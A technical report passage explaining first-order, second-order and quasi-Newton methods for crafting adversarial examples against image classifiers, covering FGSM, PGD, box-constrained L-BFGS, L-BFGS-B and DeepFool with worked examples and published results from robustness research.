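# Second-order and quasi-Newton methods for finding adversarial examples

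## What does an attack optimizer have to solve, and what does curvature add?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning classifier, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. The change is often too small for a person to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported the first ones for deep neural networks, and researchers have since used them mostly to measure how easily a network goes wrong. Finding one is an optimization problem in which the attacker leaves the network unchanged and searches over the pixels. This section assumes the white-box setting, where the attacker also knows the network's weights and can differentiate through it.

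First-order optimization methods use a function's value and slope. Second-order methods also use its curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes, and quasi-Newton methods estimate the curvature from slopes already computed. Szegedy and colleagues used a quasi-Newton method, box-constrained L-BFGS, to find adversarial examples. Most later attacks have used only the slope, which is a little surprising because in classical numerical optimization, using curvature usually saves more computation than it adds.

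### The classifier, its loss and the unit of cost

An image classifier takes an image x, a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit, so it changes exactly when a rival's logit overtakes the true class's. The difference between those two logits is the logit margin, which is 1 in this example.

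Training adjusts a classifier's weights to minimize a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class y. This loss is about 0.41 at a probability of 0.67 and about 4.6 at 0.01. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image instead. Both use backpropagation, which for an attack computes the input gradient g, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value.

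Computing g for one input takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The rest of this report calls that pair a gradient evaluation and uses it to measure the compute an attack needs, because running time also depends on the hardware and the code. Computing the loss without a gradient needs only the forward pass, which takes about half as much compute.

### Two forms of the problem

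Szegedy and colleagues asked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label l. Writing f(x) for the label of x, and r for the change, the problem is:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of r. The last condition is the box constraint, which keeps every pixel in its valid range. An attack is targeted if it must produce a particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label is enough.

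The other form fixes the size of the change in advance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, posed it as:

maximize L(x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε

where L is the loss, d the change to the image and ε the perturbation budget. The box constraint applies here too. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so this budget lets every pixel move by up to ε and puts no limit on how many do. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, contrast it with the L2 norm, which can stay small when many pixels each change a little, and with L0, a count of the pixels that change at all.

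If an attacker could solve the smallest-change problem exactly for every wrong label, it would settle whether any error lies within a given budget. The largest-loss problem doesn't quite match this goal, because the loss is only a proxy for whether the label is wrong. With three classes, for example, one point within the budget might give the true class probability 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each, so the loss is 0.92 and the label is still right. Another point might give the true class 0.45 and one rival 0.55, so the label is wrong even though the loss is only 0.80. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that raising the loss by a given amount doesn't guarantee misclassification, though it is sensible to try to raise it.

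Neither problem has an exact solver that works on large networks, since the loss is a highly irregular function of the pixels. An attack that succeeds proves that an adversarial example exists, and so puts an upper bound on the network's robustness, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because the attack may have been weak. The optimizer matters in practice because a better one gives a tighter bound.

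### Attacks that use only the gradient

Near x, the loss is roughly a linear function of the change d:

L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + g·d

Suppose the attacker trusts this model over the whole budget. The term g·d is a sum over pixels, gᵢdᵢ, and the L∞ budget restricts each dᵢ separately to the range from −ε to ε. Each term is therefore largest when dᵢ sits at the end of its range that has the same sign as gᵢ. The best perturbation is

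d = ε · sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this attack and named it the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It costs one gradient evaluation. Under an L2 budget the same argument gives a step of length ε straight along g.

The sum over pixels also explains why such tiny changes have such a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the perturbation shifts a linear score by εmn, where n is the number of weights and m is their average size. This shift grows with the number of pixels, while the largest single change stays at ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so at ε = 0.007 the shift is roughly a thousand times the typical weight. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM gives the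 exact worst-case perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

A deep network is only locally linear, so the gradient at x may be a poor guide by the time the image has moved the full ε. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

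xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

where gₜ is the input gradient at the current image xₜ, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside. For an L∞ budget the projection is trivial. It clips each pixel to the range that satisfies both the budget and the box. A pixel that starts at 0.98 with a budget of 0.03 may end anywhere from 0.95 to 1. A run of k steps costs k gradient evaluations, and attackers often repeat the run from several random starting points inside the budget.

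To test how much those starting points matter, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, although the end points lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying only on input gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. They acknowledged that random restarts of PGD cannot exclude a rare, much higher peak, but the results do suggest that such a peak would be hard to find with gradients.

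### The quadratic model

The next term in the Taylor expansion gives a model of the loss that can bend:

L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + g·d + ½ d·Hd

H is the input Hessian, the n-by-n matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the derivative at pixel i changes as pixel j changes, so the gradient at a nearby point x + d is about g + Hd. PGD finds this change in the gradient only after moving and computing a new gradient, but an attacker who has H can predict it before moving.

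Curvature helps the optimizer choose a step length and accounts for interactions between pixels. A linear model has no best distance to travel, so FGSM always goes to the edge of the budget. If the loss initially rises along d but the curvature d·Hd is negative, the quadratic model peaks at −(g·d)/(d·Hd) times d, and the modelled loss falls beyond that point. To see how pixels interact, take two pixels, measure their changes in units of the budget, and let the modelled rise in the loss be d₁ + 0.2d₂ − d₁d₂. FGSM uses only the first two terms and sets both changes to +1, for a rise of 0.2. Setting the second pixel to −1 instead gives 1.8. Because the best change to one pixel depends on the other, the optimizer can no longer choose each pixel's change separately, as FGSM does. Maximizing a general quadratic over a box is NP-hard.

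Both gains depend on the size of the step d. Halving d halves the linear term g·d but quarters the quadratic term ½ d·Hd, so for a small enough budget the linear model is nearly right and H adds little correction.

The standard way to use H is the Newton step. The quadratic model is stationary where its own gradient, g + Hd, is zero, which gives

d = −H⁻¹g

The stationary point is a minimum of the model if H has only positive eigenvalues (its curvature is then positive in every direction), a maximum if they are all negative, and a saddle if they are mixed. With one pixel, a slope of 1 and a curvature of 2, the Newton step is −0.5, which lowers the loss and so doesn't help an attacker who wants to raise it. *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (Martens, 2010), a paper on training networks, describes the usual remedy for minimization, which is to add a multiple λ of the identity matrix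 to H. This raises every eigenvalue and shortens the step. An attacker who wants to raise the loss applies the same fix to minus the loss. The plain Newton step also doesn't account for the budget or the box, so an attack has to impose both separately.

### Three ways to get curvature

An attacker can compute the full Hessian H, which has n² entries for an image with n pixel values. For the 28-by-28-pixel digits of the MNIST dataset, that is 614,656 entries.

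An optimizer can save computation by using Hessian-vector products instead of forming H. The product Hv, for a chosen vector v, is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves along v. In the simplest method, given by Martens, the gradient at x is subtracted from the gradient at x + hv for a small h, and the difference is divided by h. This takes one gradient evaluation beyond the one at x. Automatic differentiation computes the product exactly and avoids the rounding error from subtracting nearly equal gradients. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts found that this takes two to three times as long as a gradient evaluation in JAX, although it differentiated with respect to weights rather than pixels. The conjugate gradient algorithm can approximate a Newton step by solving Hd = −g using only Hessian-vector products. It builds its solution from g, Hg, H(Hg) and so on, whose span is called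 the Krylov subspace. Stopping after a few products gives a rough solution and limits the computation.

Quasi-Newton methods skip even the products. As an attack moves from one image to the next it computes a gradient at each anyway. Let s be the difference between two successive images and q the difference between their gradients. If the loss were exactly quadratic, q would equal Hs. A quasi-Newton method therefore demands that its estimate B of the Hessian satisfy

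Bs = q

This is the secant condition, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives by requiring a quadratic model of the function to match its gradient at the last two points. In one dimension, it determines the estimate as the change in slope divided by the distance moved. In n dimensions, it gives n equations for the n(n + 1)/2 unknowns of a symmetric matrix, so most of B remains undetermined. BFGS, the best-known method, determines the rest by changing its previous estimate as little as possible, in a suitable norm, while keeping it symmetric and positive definite. L-BFGS stores only the last few pairs of s and q and computes its step from them.

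The quasi-Newton estimate of curvature takes little compute but is incomplete. As *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains, the secant condition makes the quadratic model correct along the latest displacement, but not necessarily along any other. BFGS also keeps its Hessian approximation B positive definite, so it cannot represent directions of negative curvature. Because quasi-Newton attacks use only losses and gradients from the network, the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues about PGD, read literally, covers them too.

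### A long narrow valley

The textbook case for curvature is a valley that is steep across and nearly flat along its floor. Take the function

F(u, v) = ½(u² + 100v²)

whose minimum is at (0, 0). Its curvature is 1 along the floor and 100 across it. The ratio of the two, 100, is the condition number. Start at (10, 1), ten units from the minimum along the valley and one unit up its side. The gradient there is (10, 100), so the steepest way down points almost straight at the opposite wall.

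Gradient descent moves against the gradient by a fixed multiple of it. According to *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026), the best fixed multiple is 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest curvatures, here 2/101. The first step lands at about (9.80, −0.98), across the valley floor and nearly as far up the other side, but only a fiftieth of the way along the valley. Every step crosses the floor like this and multiplies the distance to the minimum by 99/101, so cutting that distance a thousandfold takes 346 steps, with one gradient evaluation each. A larger multiple would not help much, since anything above 2/100 makes the zigzag grow.

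Martens explains the Newton step as a separate calculation for each direction, in which the distance to travel is the slope divided by the curvature. Along the valley floor that is 10/1 = 10, and across it 100/100 = 1. The step from (10, 1) is therefore (−10, −1), which lands on the minimum. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that one Newton step reaches the minimum of any quadratic that has one, however badly conditioned it is. If the cross-valley curvature rises from 100 to 10,000, gradient descent needs about 34,500 steps, while Newton's method still needs one. A Newton step takes more computation than a gradient step. In two dimensions it takes one gradient and two Hessian-vector products, or about seven gradient evaluations if each product takes as much computation as three.

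A quasi-Newton method estimates some of the curvature from the gradients along the zigzag path. After the first gradient step above, the change in gradient along the displacement, divided by the distance moved, is about 99, so two gradients are enough to detect the steep direction. With exact line searches, BFGS reaches the minimum of a two-dimensional quadratic in at most two steps.

Momentum can provide some of this gain without any estimate of H. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yu. E. Nesterov's work, tests gradient descent and Nesterov's accelerated method, which carries momentum over from earlier steps, on two-dimensional quadratics. The number of gradient evaluations needed grew in proportion to the condition number for gradient descent, but only to its square root for the accelerated method. A fair test of curvature in attacks should therefore compare it with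 a well-tuned gradient method as well as the plainest one. Still, if the loss over pixels resembles this valley, an attack that uses H, or a decent estimate of it, should reach the same loss or perturbation size in fewer gradient evaluations than PGD.

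## How did the first attack use box-constrained L-BFGS?

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r to an image x that makes the network assign it a chosen label l. They write D(x, l) for the resulting image, informally the closest image to x that the network labels l. If the network already labels x as l, the solution is r = 0. Otherwise, there may be several solutions of the same length.

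### From a label condition to a penalty

An optimizer that works from gradients can't use the condition f(x + r) = l directly. The label stays constant as the pixels change and then jumps at the boundary between two classes, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives no hint of which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimize c|r| + L(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

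The loss L now uses the target label l in place of the true one, so the attacker wants to lower it, which raises the probability of l. The constant c > 0 sets the weight on the length of r relative to the loss. For a given c, box-constrained L-BFGS searches for the minimizing r, and the attacker then checks whether the network labels x + r as l. The attack is a one-dimensional search over c, with a full optimization over the pixels at each value.

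Later versions of the attack penalize the squared length of the perturbation r instead of its length. Carlini and Wagner restate the penalty this way, and so does the L-BFGS attack in *Foolbox* (2017), a Python toolbox of attacks. The plain length is not differentiable at r = 0, where a search from the original image starts, but *A Limited-Memory Quasi-Newton Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Nonsmooth Optimization* (2016) describes L-BFGS-B, the standard box-constrained L-BFGS, as a method for smooth objectives. The squared length is smooth, and its gradient at r = 0 is zero.

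### Which c does the search need?

Suppose an image has one pixel, with value 0, and two possible labels. The target label's logit starts 2 below the true label's, and raising the pixel by r narrows the gap by 4r. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is r = 0.5. The loss for the target label is ln(1 + e^(2 − 4r)), and minimizing c|r| plus this loss gives the following.

| c | best r | label |
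|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 (stopped by the box) | target |
| 1 | 0.77 | target |
| 2 | 0.50 | on the boundary |
| 3 | 0.23 | true class |
| 4 | 0 | true class |

Every c below 2 produces the target label, and a smaller c gives a larger change, so the search needs the largest c that still works. Szegedy and colleagues describe their line search as finding "the minimum c > 0" whose minimizer has label l. Taken literally, this has no answer here, because any smaller positive c also works. A c close to 0 pushes the pixel to 1, twice as far as necessary.

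Searching for the smallest c would be right if c multiplied the loss. Dividing the objective by c gives |r| + (1/c)L, so the largest weight on the length is equivalent to the smallest weight on the loss. Szegedy and colleagues report very small distortions, which suggests that their code searched in the right direction and only the description is wrong.

Carlini and Wagner keep c on the distance when they restate the method, but they correctly describe the search as finding the c that gives an adversarial example of minimum distance. In their own attack, they put c on the other term and take the smallest value that succeeds. The confusion persisted in a 2019 review by Wiyatno and colleagues, which puts c on the distance but describes trying "increasingly large values of c" until an adversarial example appears. That search could succeed at its first, smallest c and stop there with a needlessly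 large perturbation.

### When is the penalty exact?

Szegedy and colleagues state that the penalty method would give D(x, l) exactly if the loss were convex, but gives an approximation for neural networks. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph.

For any loss L, if r is the global minimizer of c|r| + L for some c > 0, then r is the shortest change that achieves a loss that low. A shorter change with an equal or lower loss would have a lower objective, which is impossible. The attack must still find a c for which the loss at r is just low enough to change the label, and then find the minimizer.

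Convexity solves both problems. A convex function has no local minima other than its global ones, so an optimizer that keeps going downhill reaches a global minimum. The lowest loss attainable at each perturbation length also forms a convex curve, and every point on that curve minimizes the penalized objective for some c.

Without convexity, there can be a change that flips the label but doesn't minimize the objective for any c. Suppose the target loss is 1 with no change, 0.6 with a change of length 0.6, and 0.05 with a change of length 1. With two classes, the label flips once the loss falls below ln 2, about 0.69, so the change of length 0.6 is enough. But it has a lower objective than no change only if c is below 0.67, and a lower objective than the change of length 1 only if c is above 1.38, so no c selects it. As c falls, the minimizer jumps from no change to the change of length 1.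 This example also assumes that L-BFGS always finds the global minimizer, but on a deep network it may stop at a local one.

The statement about convex losses also needs a condition that the 2013 paper leaves out. With three or more classes, the cross-entropy penalty can miss the smallest change even for a linear classifier, whose loss is convex. Suppose one rival class's logit is 1 above the target's and another's is 0.1 below it, and the attacker can lower each rival separately, with a change of length 1 for each unit of logit. The smallest change lowers the leading rival by 1 and leaves the other alone. But lowering the second rival also reduces the cross-entropy, so the penalty method lowers it by about 0.53 by the time the leading rival has dropped by 1, and the total length is 1.13 instead of 1.

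Choosing the target label in advance makes the problem easier. If the attacker accepts any wrong label, as in the formulation in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015), the problem is nonconvex even for a linear classifier, because the images it labels correctly form a convex region and the attacker searches everything outside it.

### The L-BFGS step

For a fixed c, the objective with the squared length is J(r) = c‖r‖² + L(x + r, l). Its gradient is g + 2cr and its matrix of second derivatives is H + 2cI, where g and H are the first and second derivatives of the target loss with respect to the input. Computing the gradient of J therefore requires one gradient evaluation of the loss. The penalty raises every eigenvalue of H by 2c, much like the multiple of the identity that Martens adds to damp a Newton step.

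BFGS keeps an estimate M of the inverse of that matrix and moves along −M∇J. After each move it has a new pair, the displacement s and the change in gradient q (most papers call it y), and it updates M:

M⁺ = (I − ρ s qᵀ) M (I − ρ q sᵀ) + ρ s sᵀ, with ρ = 1/(s·q)

The new estimate satisfies the secant condition for an inverse, M⁺q = s. It is positive definite if M was and if s·q > 0, meaning that the slope along the step increased.

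L-BFGS never writes M down. Liu and Nocedal, in *On the Limited Memory BFGS Method for Large Scale Optimization*, describe a version that deletes the oldest of its m stored pairs when a new one arrives. The product M∇J comes from a short calculation known as the two-loop recursion, which uses a working vector v:

1. Set v to the current gradient ∇J.
2. Going from the newest pair to the oldest, compute α = (s·v)/(s·q) for that pair and subtract αq from v.
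3. Multiply v by γ = (s·q)/(q·q), using the newest pair.
4. Going from the oldest pair to the newest, compute β = (q·v)/(s·q) and add (α − β)s to v, with the α saved for that pair in step 2.

The search direction is −v. Each stored pair consists of a move s and the gradient change q that went with it. The first loop therefore subtracts the part of the gradient that each pair accounts for, and the second loop adds the matching move. If there are no stored pairs, both loops are empty and the direction is a multiple of the negative gradient.

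According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning via L-BFGS Optimization* (2018), the L-BFGS recursion takes 4mn operations, where m is the number of stored vector pairs and n is the number of variables. Tabacof and Valle kept 15 pairs for images with 146,523 pixel values, which comes to about 9 million operations and 4.4 million stored numbers. The full n × n matrix would have 21 billion entries.

L-BFGS then chooses how far to go along the direction d. Liu and Nocedal try the full step first, a = 1, and accept a step length a if it satisfies the two Wolfe conditions:

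J(r + ad) ≤ J(r) + β₁a ∇J(r)·d

∇J(r + ad)·d ≥ β₂ ∇J(r)·d

where β₁ and β₂ are constants with 0 < β₁ < β₂ < 1. The first condition requires a real decrease in J. The second rejects steps that are too short, because it requires the downhill slope to have become less steep. It also guarantees that s·q > 0. Each trial length costs another gradient evaluation, so an iteration costs one gradient evaluation if the full step passes and more if it doesn't.

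### One update by hand

In the earlier valley, F(u, v) = ½(u² + 100v²), the first gradient step went from (10, 1) to about (9.80, −0.98), and the gradient changed from (10, 100) to about (9.80, −98.0). The step s is therefore about (−0.198, −1.98), and the change in gradient q is about (−0.198, −198). Dividing both by the same number doesn't affect the update, so we can use s = (1, 10) and q = (1, 1000), which gives s·q = 10,001.

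Start from M = I, the identity matrix. The first factor in the formula is

I − ρ s qᵀ = [0.9999, −0.1000; −0.0010, 0.0001]

with a semicolon between the rows. Multiplying this by its transpose gives [1.0098, −0.0010; −0.0010, 0.000001]. Adding ρ s sᵀ, which is [0.0001, 0.0010; 0.0010, 0.0100], gives

M⁺ ≈ [1.0099, −0.00001; −0.00001, 0.0100]

The true inverse has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the estimate M⁺, built from one pair, nearly matches it. The next step, −M⁺∇F, is about (−9.90, 0.98) and lands at (−0.098, 0.0001). Gradient descent needs hundreds of steps to get that close.

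This result is partly luck. The pair gives the curvature in the steep direction almost exactly but contains almost no information about the valley floor, where the starting matrix, the identity, happened to have the right curvature. L-BFGS would normally start from γI instead, and here γ is 0.01. The same pair then gives a step of (−0.003, 0.97), which stops the zigzag but hardly moves along the floor. The next full step would move only 0.1 along the floor. With the usual β₂ of 0.9, that step fails the second Wolfe condition, so the line search has to lengthen it.

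This is why the scaling matters. *adaQN* (2015), a paper on training recurrent networks, notes that with few stored pairs the method has little chance to overwrite a badly scaled starting matrix. Liu and Nocedal found that a simple scaling like γ greatly accelerated L-BFGS across their test problems. They also found that storing more pairs usually reduced the number of function evaluations, though the gain wasn't dramatic beyond a modest number of pairs.

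### Keeping every pixel in the box

L-BFGS as described so far can step outside the range from 0 to 1, and clipping the result can increase the objective. For example, with two pixels a and b and the objective 10(a + b − 1.2)² + (a − 1.5)², the starting point (0.9, 0.3) has a value of 0.36. The minimum without the box is at (1.5, −0.3). Clipping that point to the box gives (1, 0), where the objective is 0.65, higher than at the start. The first term depends on the sum of the pixels, so when the box limits one pixel, the best value of the other changes.

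To handle the box constraint, the algorithm in Byrd, Lu and Nocedal's *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization* starts each iteration by choosing which pixels to set at a bound.

1. Form a quadratic model of the objective at the current image, using the L-BFGS estimate of the curvature.
2. Follow the downhill gradient direction. When a pixel reaches 0 or 1, leave it there while the others carry on, so that the path bends at each such point. The first local minimum of the model along this path is the generalized Cauchy point.
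3. Hold fixed every pixel that is at a bound at the Cauchy point. Minimize the model over the remaining free pixels, ignoring their bounds.
4. Go from the Cauchy point towards that minimum and stop where a free pixel would leave the box.
5. Run a line search from the current image towards the resulting point, compute the new gradient and store the new pair.

In the two-pixel example, assume that the estimated curvature is correct. At (0.9, 0.3), the gradient for b is zero, so the path changes only a, and the Cauchy point is (0.955, 0.3). Neither pixel is at a bound there, so step 3 moves toward (1.5, −0.3), and step 4 stops the move at (1, 0.25), where a reaches its upper bound. The objective is now 0.275. The next iteration holds a at 1 and moves b to 0.2, which is the best point in the box, with an objective of 0.25.

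The path can have as many bends as there are pixels, and the model changes at each one. Byrd and colleagues use the structure of the limited-memory matrix to reduce the computation this requires. The first segment takes a number of operations proportional to n, each later one takes only about m², and sorting the bends adds n log n. These calculations use stored vectors and need no extra gradient evaluations. *Combining Gradient Information and Primitive Directions for High-Performance Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2024) shows that on the first iteration, before there are any pairs, the direction is the same as in the gradient projection method, so the first move uses no curvature information.

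The line search in Byrd and colleagues' report only shortens the step, so it can't guarantee that s·q > 0. If s·q isn't greater than a small multiple of q·q, they discard the new pair and keep the old ones. An attack therefore uses no curvature information from a step along which the objective curved downwards. *Scaled Projected-Directions Methods with Application to Transmission Tomography* (2020) describes the method with a different line search, by Moré and Thuente, which searches for a step length that keeps every variable within its bounds.

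### What the attack found

Szegedy and colleagues report that, for every network and every image they studied, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. The best-known examples are for AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, which classified a set of assorted images as "ostrich" after the attack altered them. The average distortion over 64 randomly chosen images was 0.006508.

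For MNIST, "Intriguing properties of neural networks" defines distortion as the square root of the average squared change per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the AlexNet figure uses the same measure, it is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 1.7 brightness steps on the usual 0–255 scale.

They tested MNIST more systematically, with six small networks. Three were linear softmax classifiers that differed only in weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Two had two hidden layers of sigmoid units, and one put a softmax on top of a sparse autoencoder with 400 sigmoid units. They also trained each network with L-BFGS. The last column of the table gives the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training set to 0%.

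| Network | Test error | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear softmax, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear softmax, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid, 100-100-10 | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Sigmoid, 200-200-10 | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with softmax, 400-10 | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The heavily regularized linear model was the hardest to fool, but it misclassified a fifth of the ordinary test images. The sigmoid networks were much more accurate and about as easy to fool as the least regularized linear model. This similarity poses a difficulty for any explanation of adversarial examples that depends on depth.

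For the linear models the loss is convex, so the penalty method should come close to the true minimum distortion, apart from the error from having ten classes. For the other models, the distortions in the table are upper bounds on that minimum, because L-BFGS may have missed a smaller change.

These are easy conditions for a quasi-Newton method because the inputs have only 784 pixels and sigmoid units are smooth, so the second derivatives exist everywhere and change gradually. Szegedy and colleagues had no results yet for convolutional networks on MNIST.

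Random noise caused far fewer errors than adversarial changes. On the 100-100-10 network, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 caused 100% error, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused none and noise of 0.3 caused 5%. In a separate illustration, noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range of pixel values, made the digits hard for people to read, but accuracy was still 51%. The direction of the change therefore matters much more than its size, and the optimizer is used to find that direction.

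They also tested the examples made for each network on the others. The heavily regularized linear model's examples fooled the two sigmoid networks 48.1% and 47% of the time, but those examples were also the most distorted. Examples made for the 100-100-10 network caused 6.6% error on the 200-200-10 network, and examples made for the 200-200-10 network caused 20.3% error on the 100-100-10 network. This transfer is real, since both networks had 0% error on the same images before the change. The 100-100-10 examples also caused 21.1% error on the heavily regularized model, but its error on unmodified training images was already 21.2%.

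"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports a first attempt at a defence, in which a 100-100-10 network was trained with a continually replaced pool of adversarial examples mixed into its training data. Its test error fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The method helped only when adversarial examples were also generated for the outputs of the hidden layers.

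### Early reuse of the method

Tabacof and Valle used L-BFGS-B to test whether adversarial images are isolated points or fill whole regions. The attack optimizes over pixels, and even their largest images had only 146,523 pixel values, far fewer than the number of weights in a large network. They thought this was few enough for second-order methods, which they expected to converge faster.

Their paper also fully describes the search over c. They start with a very small weight on the loss and double it until the attack succeeds. Then they bisect between 0, which always fails, and the value that worked. Each solve starts from the distortion found by the previous one and runs for at most 150 iterations. If the attack takes ten doublings to succeed, the bisection needs about ten more solves, for a total of up to about 3,000 iterations per image. This amount of computation is a large part of why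 attackers later dropped the method.

Tabacof and Valle made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a logistic classifier and a convolutional network on MNIST, and the OverFeat network on ImageNet. They then added random noise to each adversarial image and checked whether its label changed. Moving all the images out of the adversarial region took noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial distortion, especially on ImageNet. The original images were more stable under noise than the adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that random sampling rarely finds. Tabacof and Valle's result is compatible with that description, because an optimizer can reach a wide region that random noise added to the original image rarely hits.

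Sabour and colleagues, also in 2015, used L-BFGS-B with a different objective. They changed an image slightly so that its activations inside the network, not just its label, resembled those of an unrelated image. They limited how much each pixel could change instead of penalizing the length of the total change. This limit is a box constraint, so L-BFGS-B can enforce it directly, without a search for c.

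## Why did gradient-only attacks replace L-BFGS?

Tabacof and Valle's L-BFGS attack could take about 3,000 iterations per image, which is practical for studying a few hundred images. Adversarial training needs far more adversarial examples, because the network keeps changing and old examples may no longer fool it. Attacking each of MNIST's 60,000 training images once at that rate would take at least 180 million gradient evaluations.

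### One signed step for adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues gave this cost as a reason to look for a faster attack. In their view, adversarial training had been impractical until then because of the "expensive constrained optimization in the inner loop". They didn't publish timings for L-BFGS, although Goodfellow and Szegedy had both worked on the 2013 paper. Their replacement, FGSM, needs only one gradient evaluation per image and caused these error rates:

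| Network | Dataset | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

FGSM makes much larger changes to images than L-BFGS does. At ε = 0.25, it moves MNIST pixels by a quarter of their range, whereas L-BFGS fooled small sigmoid networks on every image with a root-mean-square change of about 0.06. The comparison is rough because the networks differ.

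Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST by averaging the loss on each clean image with the loss on its FGSM version. The network's test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. With larger layers and a different rule for when to stop training, it averaged 0.782% over five runs. The error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but this test used the same one-step attack as the training. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, list the tendency to overfit to the attack used during training as a main drawback of adversarial training.

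FGSM therefore solved the training problem that L-BFGS couldn't, at least in part. It didn't solve the original problem of finding the smallest change.

### DeepFool's timings against L-BFGS

The first direct comparison on that problem came from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. Their attack treats the logits as linear functions of the pixels around the current image. If a rival's logit is behind the true class's by an amount m, and w is the gradient of the difference between them, the shortest step that closes the gap is

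r = m w / ‖w‖²

DeepFool computes this step for each rival class, takes the shortest, and repeats from the new image until the label changes. It then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% so that it crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that, with two classes, this is Newton's method for finding a root of an equation. That method needs only first derivatives, while Newton's method for minimizing a function also needs the Hessian H.

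They measured distortion as the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image, and timed each attack on a laptop without using a GPU:

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 in 110 ms | 0.25 in over 4 s | 1.0 in 20 ms |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 in 50 ms | 0.12 in over 2 s | 0.39 in 10 ms |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 in 1,100 ms | 0.024 in over 50 s | 0.12 in 180 ms |
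| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 in 220 ms | 0.039 in over 7 s | 0.13 in 50 ms |

L-BFGS took more than 30 times as long as DeepFool and found adversarial changes that were 4% to 30% larger. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues left L-BFGS out of their ImageNet tests and wrote that it doesn't scale to large datasets.

The table compares whole attacks, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the optimizer. The L-BFGS attack solves a series of penalized problems with different values of c, while DeepFool has no c. A gradient method would also have been slow if it had to repeat its work for every c. The two attacks also use different objectives, cross-entropy for L-BFGS and logit differences for DeepFool.

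By the time of the 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences, the standard view was that L-BFGS had a high success rate but needed a lot of computation. The organizers, Kurakin and colleagues, repeat this view without offering measurements. They describe FGSM as needing little computation but having a low success rate, and recommend iterative gradient attacks of about 40 steps as a compromise. They add that rounding an image to 8 bits per pixel can sometimes defeat L-BFGS, but this would be true of any attack that stops just past the decision boundary.

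### A new box, a new loss and a new optimizer

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty approach of the 2013 attack and changed almost everything else in it. They minimize

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the change to the image and f is a function that should be zero or less exactly when the network gives the target label.

Their first change concerned the box. Earlier attackers used L-BFGS-B because it handles the box constraint itself, which most optimizers don't. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as

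½(tanh(w) + 1)

and searched over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel, and any unconstrained optimizer will do. A pixel that starts at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so they scale by slightly more than ½.

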